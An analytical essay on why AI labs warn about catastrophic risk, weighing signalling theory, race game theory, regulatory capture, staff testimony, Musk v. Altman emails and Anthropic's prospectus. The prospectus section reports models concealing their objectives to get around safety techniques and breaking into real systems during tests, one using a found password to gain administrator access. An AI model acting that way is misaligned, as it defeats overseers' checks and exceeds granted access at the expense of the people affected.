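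How much should a listener learn from a warning and a pause? Take an observer who thinks a lab is as likely to be sincere as not. Suppose 90% of sincere labs issue warnings and 60% of insincere ones do too. These numbers are invented. After a warning, the probability that the lab is sincere is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

Now suppose 30% of sincere labs and 5% of insincere labs make a costly pause, whether or not they have also issued a warning. If this lab pauses, the probability becomes

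0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.9.

The pause is far more informative than the warning because sincere labs are six times as likely as insincere ones to pause, but only one and a half times as likely to warn. If the lab doesn't pause, the probability that it is sincere falls only from 0.6 to about 0.53, because most sincere labs don't pause either. Silence would have been more damaging, since an observer who heard no warning would have lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.2. With these numbers, once most labs issue warnings, an insincere lab has good reason to issue one too.

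A tenth warning may add almost nothing to the first, since the same motives probably produced both. An observer should revise their view again only in response to something new, such as a more specific admission or a greater sacrifice by the company.

### Why a company might publish bad test results

The analysis changes when outsiders can check a statement. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a seller who can withhold information but can't lie will disclose almost all of it if buyers know it exists. Economists call this unravelling.

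Suppose four labs have measured how often their models misbehave, with scores of 10, 30, 50 and 70, where lower is better. If all stay silent, the public assumes each has the average score, 40. The lab with 10 publishes because it looks worse than it is. The average of the other three is now 50, so the lab with 30 publishes. That raises the average of the remaining two to 60, so the lab with 50 publishes too. The lab with 70 gains nothing by publishing, but the public can infer its score from its silence. So a lab may publish a mediocre or alarming result because people would assume something worse if it didn't.

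Unravelling could explain some of what labs put in system cards and incident reports, but not a forecast of human extinction, which nobody can verify. It also fails when the public doesn't know whether a lab ran a test, because a silent lab may have no result to report. A law that forces labs to say which tests they ran might therefore lead to more disclosure than a general appeal for openness.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. Between them are statements that a speaker can fake only at a significant penalty. Securities law and California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk have moved some of the labs' statements towards the middle, but a chief executive's essay about the 2030s is still close to cheap talk.

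### GPT-4, Claude and "Decoding Intentions"

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea of costly signals to AI. It counted a statement as costly if backing down would damage the speaker's political standing, reputation or finances, a broader definition than Spence's. A lab can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money it won't recover on test facilities at the start, or accept a continuing burden, such as ongoing verification. It can also invest in work whose cost it may later recover, such as research into models that are easier to interpret.

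Two of the CSET report's examples concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a long system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. CSET thought researchers found the card useful, but that it did little to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier without comparable documentation, and the rush that followed overshadowed the card. Google, for example, created a fast track through its safety and ethics reviews.

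Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 and held it back until another company released something similarly capable. CSET treated the forgone revenue as an installment cost and judged that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. Amodei has since said Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the decision, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

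The delay is better evidence than any essay, but it is a limited signal. Outsiders could not see at the time what Anthropic was giving up, and the account of it comes mostly from the company. A young company short of computing power or unsure of its product might have waited anyway. Anthropic also released Claude less than four months after ChatGPT, so it declined to go first but did not stay out of the market.

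CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, was cautious too, telling Axios (2023) that it was still unclear how well such signalling worked. He pointed to another signal, Altman's habit of reassuring governments that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board did so in November 2023, but Altman was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave, so the board's power over him was weaker than it had looked. According to Fortune (2024), Helen Toner, who sat on that board and co-wrote the CSET report, said that Altman was enraged because the report compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI. If she is right, he thought such comparisons mattered.

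A signal can also stop being good evidence of a company's intentions as time passes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could assure rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, and describes two problems that apply equally well to AI labs. A loss that deters a weak actor may matter little once the actor is strong, and its leaders or their aims may change. Anthropic gave up some revenue in 2022, when it was a small company with no public product, but that is limited evidence of what it would give up in late 2026 as a very large listed company.

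### Belief, advertising and recruitment

The simplest explanation is that the people who issue the warnings believe them. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to human existence in 2015, before he had an AI company to promote. Belief also explains why researchers with little to gain from publicity use strong language. Axios reported, for example, that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

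One objection is that someone who believed this would stop. The labs' leaders reply that others would build the technology anyway, perhaps less carefully, so the case for their sincerity depends on the race discussed below. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's deep-learning research group, writes in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that he has seen people begin with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. They then feel obliged to stay consistent with their public position. On this account, a speaker can be sincere and still hold the belief because it was rewarded. Public essays can't show whether leaders are sincere, but private messages dismissing the dangers they described in public would be strong evidence that they aren't. Ng himself warns that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

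Ng also gives the best short version of the advertising explanation, which is that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". A frightening claim can therefore attract investors as well as cheap publicity, and it lets a company present itself as the safe supplier of a dangerous product. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" in its marketing. She objects that Anthropic's policies have focused on possible catastrophes and neglected harm from existing chatbots, including ordinary errors. Claude has already helped people commit fraud and steal government data.

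Advertising of this kind should lose its effect over time. If every lab gains from seeming powerful, every lab will make the same claim, and investors should learn to ignore it, just as Sally's employer learns to ignore her when she always asks for the better job. A lab can also show capability more convincingly with a working product or a test score. Fear also hurts business. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and adding to opposition to data centres (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei answered that the public's distrust had deeper causes and that "a glitzy marketing campaign" would not cure it.

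A warning can impress investors and business customers while alarming voters, so Baker's complaint does not refute the advertising explanation. A warning that makes the product less attractive to buyers would count against it. Jakub Pachocki's admission that OpenAI's main way of monitoring its models is becoming less reliable comes close, since a customer is unlikely to pay more for a model that is harder to supervise. Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, recounted by The Next Web, that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release is much more ambiguous. The company gave up sales for a time, but the announcement was also very effective advertising for the model's abilities.

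Employees can check more of what they hear than other audiences can. Few people are able to train frontier models, and many of them worry about the results. Some might accept lower pay or turn down a rival to work where managers share that concern. Amodei's career fits this explanation. He left OpenAI with several colleagues over differences in vision and approach, and they founded Anthropic.

A lab can't recruit for long on empty promises about safety if its staff see internal test results and know which safety projects lack computing power. Recruitment may therefore help keep a company honest, even if its leaders first spoke about risk only to attract staff. But staff can also grow attached to their shares, their colleagues or the work itself, and stay after the company breaks its promises. The recruitment explanation would be weaker if a lab kept issuing warnings that its researchers neither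 wanted nor believed, or if its public statements stayed the same after people left over safety. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. This fits the explanation, although Coxon had left a competitor and Altman had many other reasons to say it that September.

### Rules and lawsuits

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve itself. As Kahn summarises the charge, Amodei is using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

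A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this in 1983 as raising rivals' costs. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large firm's cost per unit and $3 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $2. The large firm earns an extra dollar on each unit it still sells. Many compliance costs are also fixed. A $50 million testing programme would take less than 0.1% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course for in August 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million.

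Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained the same year how such rules win support. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. A politician could quote the Baptists and satisfy both groups. In his June 2023 essay Why AI Will Save the World, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI and cast the chief executives who ask for regulation as bootleggers. Yandle's explanation holds even if the Baptists are sincere and the ban is a good one, and a lab's leaders could be Baptists and bootleggers at once.

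The charge appeared the day after the extinction statement, when an article in The Conversation argued that licences for AI developers, which Altman had suggested at the White House, would protect companies whose methods anyone could copy. Emad Mostaque, then head of the start-up Stability AI, said that licences "are a kinda moat". Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, makes a fuller version of the charge in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), where he objects to Amodei's call for a federal power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. He argues that small companies could not afford the tests and that limits on open models would push their users to pay for models such as Claude. He compares this to letting established drug companies write the approval rules for generic medicines.

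Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending. These exemptions address Miller's point about a ten-person start-up, but they don't fully address the point about open models, because the strongest open models come from large developers that no small-company exemption would cover.

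Yet people with no model to sell have reached similar conclusions about open models. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that developers who may need to restrict a dangerous model should not release frontier models openly, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy. A rule against open release can protect both the public and Anthropic's sales, so a lab's support for it is weak evidence of its motive. Kahn adds that rules can be worthwhile even if they favour larger firms. Chains find San Francisco's food regulations easier to follow, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. If a lab supported a rule that would burden it more than its rivals, that would be strong evidence against the capture explanation, especially if the rule had a real chance of passing. Lobbying records are a better test of Amodei's claim than his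 own description of his proposals.

A company may also ask for mild rules because it fears harsh ones. Suppose it sees a 40% chance of a law that would cost it 10, for an expected cost of 4. If a milder law costs 2 and reduces the chance of the harsh one to 10%, the expected total is 3 (2 plus 10% of 10), and the company should support the milder law even if it thinks neither law is needed. In January, Amodei openly used part of this reasoning to argue for limited rules.

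Pre-emption works best when strict rules are already likely. Before then, a warning about extinction may create demand for such rules, so a company that simply wanted to be left alone would do better to reassure people. It is hard to explain as pre-emption Altman's request for regulation in 2015, when Washington was not planning any, or any warning that continues after the threat of strict legislation has passed. Pre-emption better explains cases where a lab describes a grave danger and then supports the weakest measure under discussion.

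Legal protection explains the more cautious documents. A manufacturer that fails to warn of a known hazard may be liable for the injuries, and shareholders can sue over risks that a prospectus left out. Anthropic's long list of risk factors for investors looks much as this theory predicts.

A warning can also hurt the company in court, however. It helps prove that the company knew of the danger, and it offers little protection against claims by bystanders who never agreed to take the risk. A lawyer concerned only with liability would therefore approve a broad list of possible harms but delete specific admissions of fault. When no law requires such admissions, they are evidence against the idea that companies issue warnings to limit their liability. Anthropic's August admission that alignment problems had contributed to the break-ins is an example.

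### Why no lab wants to slow down alone

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", The Next Web reported. Axios called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma. Whether that term fits depends on how the labs value the danger, as a two-lab game shows. In each cell, Lab A's payoff comes first.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
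|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down doesn't change the outcome, because each lab would break it.

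If both labs become convinced that racing is dangerous for everyone, including the winner, we can model this by subtracting 2 from each lab's payoff whenever at least one of them races.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **Lab A races** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B slows, A now does better by slowing too, since 3 is more than 2. If B races, A should still race, since 0 is more than −2. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable in this game, and each lab's choice depends on what it expects from the other. If *p* is the probability that B slows, A gets 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average by slowing and 2*p* by racing. Slowing is better only when *p* is above two thirds.

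A lab can thus sincerely want to slow down and still race, because it is only 60% sure that its rival will slow down. A promise from the rival doesn't help much, and an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann, which Sobel describes, explains why. Even a lab that intends to race wants its competitor to slow down, since it gets 2 from racing alone and 0 if both race. It would therefore promise to slow down whether or not it planned to.

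Verification can make each lab more confident that the other has slowed. It also limits the damage if the other cheats, because the cautious lab finds out early and can resume work. If early detection reduces that lab's loss from 2 to 0.5, it needs to be only one-third sure that its rival has slowed. This is why Anthropic's June pledge depends on systems for checking other developers, and why Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company. More competitors make the problem harder. With five independent rivals, any one of which could spoil the result, a lab without verification would need to be about 92% sure that each had slowed.

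The labs in this game also have a reason to warn one another publicly about the danger. If the shared loss from racing is *d*, a lab does better by slowing when its confidence *p* is above 2/(1 + *d*). A loss of 1 or less leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, while a loss of 3 reduces the required confidence to one half. A warning that convinces a rival's leaders the loss would be large can therefore make cooperation easier, even if the speaker gives up nothing by issuing it. But those leaders may not believe the warning, because they may suspect that the speaker wants them to fall behind.

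Alaga and Schuett describe one possible scheme in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it. Other developers would hear of the result and pause work on similar models, and all would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. By default, the scheme relies on goodwill. A shared auditor with the right to read documents and interview staff would make it more credible, and a law could make it compulsory. They consider antitrust law a serious obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking it. This legal risk gives labs a reason to ask the government for help even if they trust one another.

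Critics can fairly reply that the race is also a convenient excuse. A lab that thinks the danger is exaggerated is still in the first game and intends to race, but it can make the same conditional pledge and won't have to act on it unless somebody builds the verification system. The payoffs also assume two equal labs. A lab with a comfortable lead could slow a little and stay ahead, so Karpf's claim that Anthropic is winning matters here. The race explanation would fail if a lab rejected a workable inspection scheme or kept going at full speed after its rivals had verifiably slowed.

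The explanations differ most in when they lead us to expect warnings and in what a lab should do once caution becomes expensive.

| Explanation | When warnings should increase | What the lab should do when caution is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | When internal evidence of danger gets worse | Accept some losses, including ones that bring no publicity |
| Advertising of capability | Around product launches and fundraising | Avoid long delays for paying customers |
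| Burdening rivals | While lawmakers are writing rules | Support rules that cost others more |
| Pre-empting stricter rules | When a strict law becomes likely | Accept mild rules and oppose strict ones |
| Protection from liability | In legal filings and after lawsuits | Disclose broad risks but admit little fault |
| Recruiting and keeping staff | When researchers are leaving or hard to hire | Make concessions that employees can see |
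| Escape from a race | When rivals are close and danger seems near | Press for inspections, and slow down if rivals verifiably do |

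## Evidence on motives from staff, internal documents and investors

Public essays can't show whether a lab's leaders believe their own warnings, because someone with any of the motives above could have written them. Private messages are better evidence, as is testimony from people who risked losing money or their careers by giving it.

### Staff testimony

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone but the companies, The Hill reported. Whistleblower law gave them little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that concerned them. They asked the labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk.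 The signatories also mentioned fear of retaliation, and six withheld their names.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed by name, had left OpenAI that spring. He refused to promise never to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped its policy of tying shares to that promise after journalists reported it. His refusal is still a costly signal that he meant what he said, because he believed at the time that he would lose the shares.

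Because of these agreements, the public heard mainly from people willing to risk a lawsuit or their shares. Two years later, when OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Pacing the Frontier letter, 24% of its first-day signatories were anonymous, compared with 46% of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter. Thirteen people are too few for a firm comparison, but staff probably speak more freely when their managers agree with them. For the same reason, a letter that managers endorse is weaker evidence of what staff think independently.

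The departures of February 2026 are harder to interpret, because people leave jobs for several reasons at once. One Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves". An OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns, which need not mean fear of extinction. Hieu Pham, who was still at OpenAI, wrote that he could "finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported these cases together, but added that most people at the companies still expected to steer the technology without serious damage to society.

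When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that this was "not a marketing stunt", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He said that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks also said that commercial pressure is one reason the companies keep going, according to City AM.

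Hubinger's admission that there was no plan is the hardest of these remarks to explain as advertising, since Anthropic markets itself as the careful lab and was weeks from publishing its prospectus. But three people are a small sample of a company with more than 3,000 employees, and their worries could be shared by nearly all staff or by only one in a hundred.

Anthropic's employees are also not independent witnesses, because people join the company out of worry about AI and then work among others who share it. In *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, a profile for The Information, Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati (2026) reported that much of the early staff had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members consider AI a threat to humanity's survival. Employees call Amodei's twice-monthly company meetings "Dario's Vision Quests", and one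 major investor described him as "more of a religious leader than he is a CEO". Marks's remark about seniority has a similar weakness. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its most senior people would be among the most worried even if they had learned nothing from their positions.

Anthropic staff could sell 10% of their shares on November 19, the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Hubinger and Marks had talked of extinction two months earlier. They had a financial reason to do so if such talk raises the share price by making Anthropic look powerful, but they spoke against their own interest if it scares buyers off.

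Coxon's claim about private fear matters most, because it would mean that leaders tone their warnings down. Economic models of cheap talk predict that a speaker who leans towards reassurance is especially credible when he sounds alarmed. However, the claim is hearsay about people he did not name, and he had resigned in order to raise the alarm. It has some support from Axios, whose reporters talked with dozens of people inside OpenAI and Anthropic over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". But people choose what they tell reporters, so leaders' written messages to one another would be better evidence.

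### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

A lawsuit has made some of that evidence public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that on May 18 the jury found that he had sued too late, and that the judge said substantial evidence supported the finding. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, so the verdict did not address anyone's motives. The emails are still useful evidence, but two hostile parties chose which ones to show.

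The private messages match the public statements about danger. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity. In May, he told Musk in an email that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop people from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he promised that the new project would "aggressively support all regulation". A month later he called safety "a first-class requirement".

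The founders also planned for the danger. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists an October 2015 email in which Altman proposed a Safety Board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk wrote that month that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He had publicly described AI in almost the same words a year earlier.

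However, Altman had a reason to stress danger when writing to Musk, who was well known for fearing AI. The email that proposed the Safety Board also asked Musk for $100 million, so even these messages were partly a pitch. Altman was also thinking about publicity. He and Musk had discussed a public letter calling for regulation, and in June 2015 Altman suggested holding it back until the lab was under way. This is the closest the early emails come to showing a founder treating a warning as a communications tool, but the suggestion concerned timing, and Altman had already called for regulation on his blog.

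Evidence from September 2017 is less open to this objection. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, in an email that his proposed terms would let him end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and said it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become the dictator. They also asked Altman in the email, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. If Brockman and Sutskever had talked about AI danger only to attract money, they would probably not have raised it to oppose their main funder's terms. But they also wanted a share of control for themselves, so their objection was partly self-interested.

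The private record differs more from the public one on competition. OpenAI presented itself in December 2015 as a research lab for everyone's benefit, but its founders often wrote privately about beating Google. In January 2018 Musk warned the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". In December 2018 he put its chance of being relevant, without drastic change, at "0%. Not 1%." Shivon Zilis, Musk's aide and later an OpenAI board member, told him there was little chance of a good future unless someone slowed Demis Hassabis down.

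These messages also suggest that a promise in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 constrained the company less than it appeared to. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to building AGI, and DeepMind was the rival most likely to get that close. But seven months before the Charter, Brockman and Sutskever had written that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so they probably would not have judged DeepMind safety-minded enough to qualify.

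The gap between OpenAI's public statements and its founders' private discussions was widest on money. Altman wrote in his draft of the 2015 launch announcement that OpenAI had no financial obligations and could focus on helping humanity. By the autumn of 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that would attract investors and give employees a stake, according to Local News Matters' account of Brockman's cross-examination. One version would have given Musk 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. OpenAI did not announce its for-profit arm to the public until March 2019.

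In 2017, while the founders were arguing over Musk's terms, Brockman asked in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (The Standard, *Elon Musk trial against Sam Altman to reveal OpenAI power struggle*). He testified that he had started to think about the question because a for-profit company was under discussion, and OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary out of context. The line shows that he wanted to be rich but not that he doubted the danger, and the email about an AGI dictatorship dates from the same period.

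Altman told Musk in August 2018 that he planned to take no equity, writing "I'm not doing this for the money anyway". He added that he might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that was not AGI. The attached term sheet advised investors to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation" and gave OpenAI's principles priority over any duty to make a profit. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman argued at the trial that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop powerful AI safely. If that is true, OpenAI needed money to pursue its mission, but the same argument would also suit someone who had come to care mainly about money.

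Musk's messages fit a wish for control at least as well as a wish for caution. In December 2016 he told colleagues that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake because its sense of urgency was too low. After deciding to leave the board, he planned to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested in court that Musk's safety concerns grew whenever somebody else was in charge. OpenAI published many of the 2017 emails to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company. The emails support Savitt's suggestion about Musk's motives, although Savitt was representing the opposing side.

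The founders were also less committed to openness in private than in public. At its launch OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, in an email that OpenAI released in 2024, Sutskever told fellow founders that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as AI came closer, though sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". He had already told Altman that "the whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. These messages directly support the recruitment explanation, although the founders recruited with openness and mission more than with warnings of catastrophe.

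No exhibit in Field's list, which runs to April 30, contains a message in which a founder dismissed the dangers he described in public. Musk's lawyers could demand documents and had strong reason to look for such a message, because it would have helped them show that Altman had deceived Musk. The absence of one is moderately good evidence that the founders believed in the danger in OpenAI's early years. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because most of the exhibits date from before 2021, when OpenAI had no mass-market product.

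### What reporters learned about Anthropic

No trial has made Anthropic's internal documents public, so the evidence about its leaders' motives comes from journalists and mostly unnamed sources. Weinberg and colleagues trace Amodei's worries to a time when they brought him little commercial benefit. At a talk in Washington in November 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared that AI systems would act too fast for people "to supervise, give the go-ahead to, or maybe even understand". In 2019, according to a former OpenAI leader, the safety team held up Microsoft's $1 billion investment for several months because it worried that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained, might be AGI. The fear was wrong, but the delay was expensive for a young company short of cash, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such worries were marketing.

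Early in 2026, a director suggested that Anthropic run a charm offensive about benefits such as drug discovery. Amodei refused, telling the meeting that "the stakes here are more existential". But Anthropic did advertise that summer, with a World Cup television commercial that opened on dark images, including a row of tombstones. The refusal and the commercial show that Amodei disliked cheerful publicity but that Anthropic was willing to use danger in its advertising.

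Amodei has also accepted lower profits for safety. In 2025 Anthropic built filters to catch conversations about biological weapons, but they were costly to run and often flagged harmless conversations. When the finance team complained about the effect on margins, he insisted on keeping the filters, according to a person who spoke to Weinberg and colleagues. He has been more flexible about who invests in the company. In a message to staff about taking investment from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business. Both accounts reached the press through people who know him, and their reasons for talking may differ depending on whether they are friends or critics.

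### The June warnings and the share sales

The accusation that AI labs' warnings are marketing ahead of an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, rests mostly on timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* sets out how closely the labs' warnings and commercial steps followed one another in 2026.

| Date | Warning | Commercial step |
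|---|---|---|
| Late May | | Anthropic raises $65 billion at a reported valuation of $965 billion |
| June 1 | | Anthropic confidentially submits a draft prospectus |
| June 4 | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* | |
| June 8 | Altman and Pachocki propose an international body that could slow AI | OpenAI confidentially submits its own draft |
| June 9 | | Anthropic releases its Claude Fable 5 model |
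| June 10 | Amodei calls for binding regulation | |

The psychologist Gary Marcus said the labs' talk of slowing down struck him as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to soothe a hostile public, as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. His charge differs from the claim that labs boast of danger to excite investors. Calming public anger before a share sale also reduces the chance of hostile laws, which investors care about.

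The coincidence of dates is less striking given that each lab was releasing new models every four to six weeks, according to the same article. At that rate, any warning would fall within three weeks of a launch. The labs also raise money so often that most warnings will fall near a funding round. Neither proposal was new, since OpenAI had asked for an international authority in 2023.

The companies' statements after their share sales were called off or completed are a better test of their motives. Altman supported pacing in September, around the time he confirmed that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Eleven days later, Amodei asked for legal limits on the speed of AI development and delayed the training of Anthropic's next model. A company that warned only to sell its IPO would have had no reason to keep warning afterwards, let alone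 to delay its own model. Still, both labs need further capital, and Anthropic's staff have most of their shares left to sell.

US securities law gives another reason for doubt. It restricts publicity that could raise demand for shares before investors have a prospectus, and regulators can delay an offering over such publicity. Anthropic kept its June 1 notice to a few dry sentences, as the rules require. Essays about extinction fall outside those rules if they are part of a company's normal communications, but lawyers would still have had reason to object if they thought the essays raised demand for shares.

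### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus must list material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should judge whether an event that may never happen is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. A 1% chance of an accident that would wipe out a company worth $1.3 trillion is an expected loss of $13 billion, so the company's lawyers would insist on mentioning the risk even if they thought the accident very unlikely.

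They also lose little by adding one more risk, so the sentence about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is weak evidence of candour. The length of the section is weak evidence too. Mills reports 50,400 words for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is not accused of endangering humanity, and 69,800 for Anthropic. According to Ortutay, the section is 38 pages long for SpaceX, which also trains frontier models, and 93 for Anthropic.

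Anthropic's more specific admissions are stronger evidence of which risks its lawyers considered real. Nolan reported that the company told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic said that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, much of which its models now perform. It also disclosed that four models had broken into real systems during tests, and that one had used a password it found to gain administrator access and view someone's personal information. US courts have let shareholders sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had happened, so Anthropic probably had to disclose the break-ins. But its lawyers also had good reason to remove any alarming claim that the company's records could not support.

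*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in order to sound like a normal business. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic used danger to raise its share price, the prospectus should have emphasized danger more than its other statements did. The restraint fits Coxon's picture of leaders who soften their language for outsiders, although lawyers soften everybody's language in this way.

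Ortutay sees it differently, writing that AI's enormous risk combined with its enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The founders' letter supports her reading, since it presents the company as a way to gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The two readings are compatible, because Anthropic told investors that the field is dangerous and that Anthropic is the right company to manage the danger, but said less about the chance that it would fail.

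Most importantly, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as aiming at "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. By his reading, the company says it will lose to rivals if it does not get there. In June, *When AI builds itself* presented the same process as a route to losing control. A company caught in a race could sincerely hold both views. But investors who buy its shares are paying for the process it warned about, and will expect Anthropic to deliver it.

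Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and stressed that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI's filing can't yet be compared, because a confidential draft becomes public only shortly before a share sale and OpenAI has postponed its sale.

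### How investors reacted

Several investors wanted fewer warnings, which counts against the idea that warnings work as advertising to investors. Weinberg and colleagues reported that one fund manager who had met Anthropic wished that Amodei would "stop scaring everyone", and that some existing shareholders complained in private chats that his support for regulation was hurting the company. Before investing, one investor had noted as an unusual risk that Amodei did not seem to care about making money. However, an Anthropic investor said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that the warnings were credible, and that it was unclear who else in the industry would speak so candidly.

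Customers have responded more favorably to caution. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reported that Anthropic's reputation for safety was helping it win large business customers when it was valued at $183 billion. After Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, it lost government work, but its app rose to first place in the Apple and Android stores. Investor Patrick Hable told Fortune (2026) that he expected a "net positive". These cases suggest that customers reward a company for seeming trustworthy, but don't show that they reward it for predicting extinction.

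Economists have a standard way to measure how news affects a company's value, called an event study. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market and then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

where α and β describe the usual relationship. A return on the day of a warning that lay far outside the normal range would suggest that the warning moved the price. Nobody appears to have published an event study of the labs' warnings, and one would have been difficult to do. Neither leading lab had listed shares before November 19, and Amodei's essay of November 30 came after only six trading days, too few to estimate α and β.

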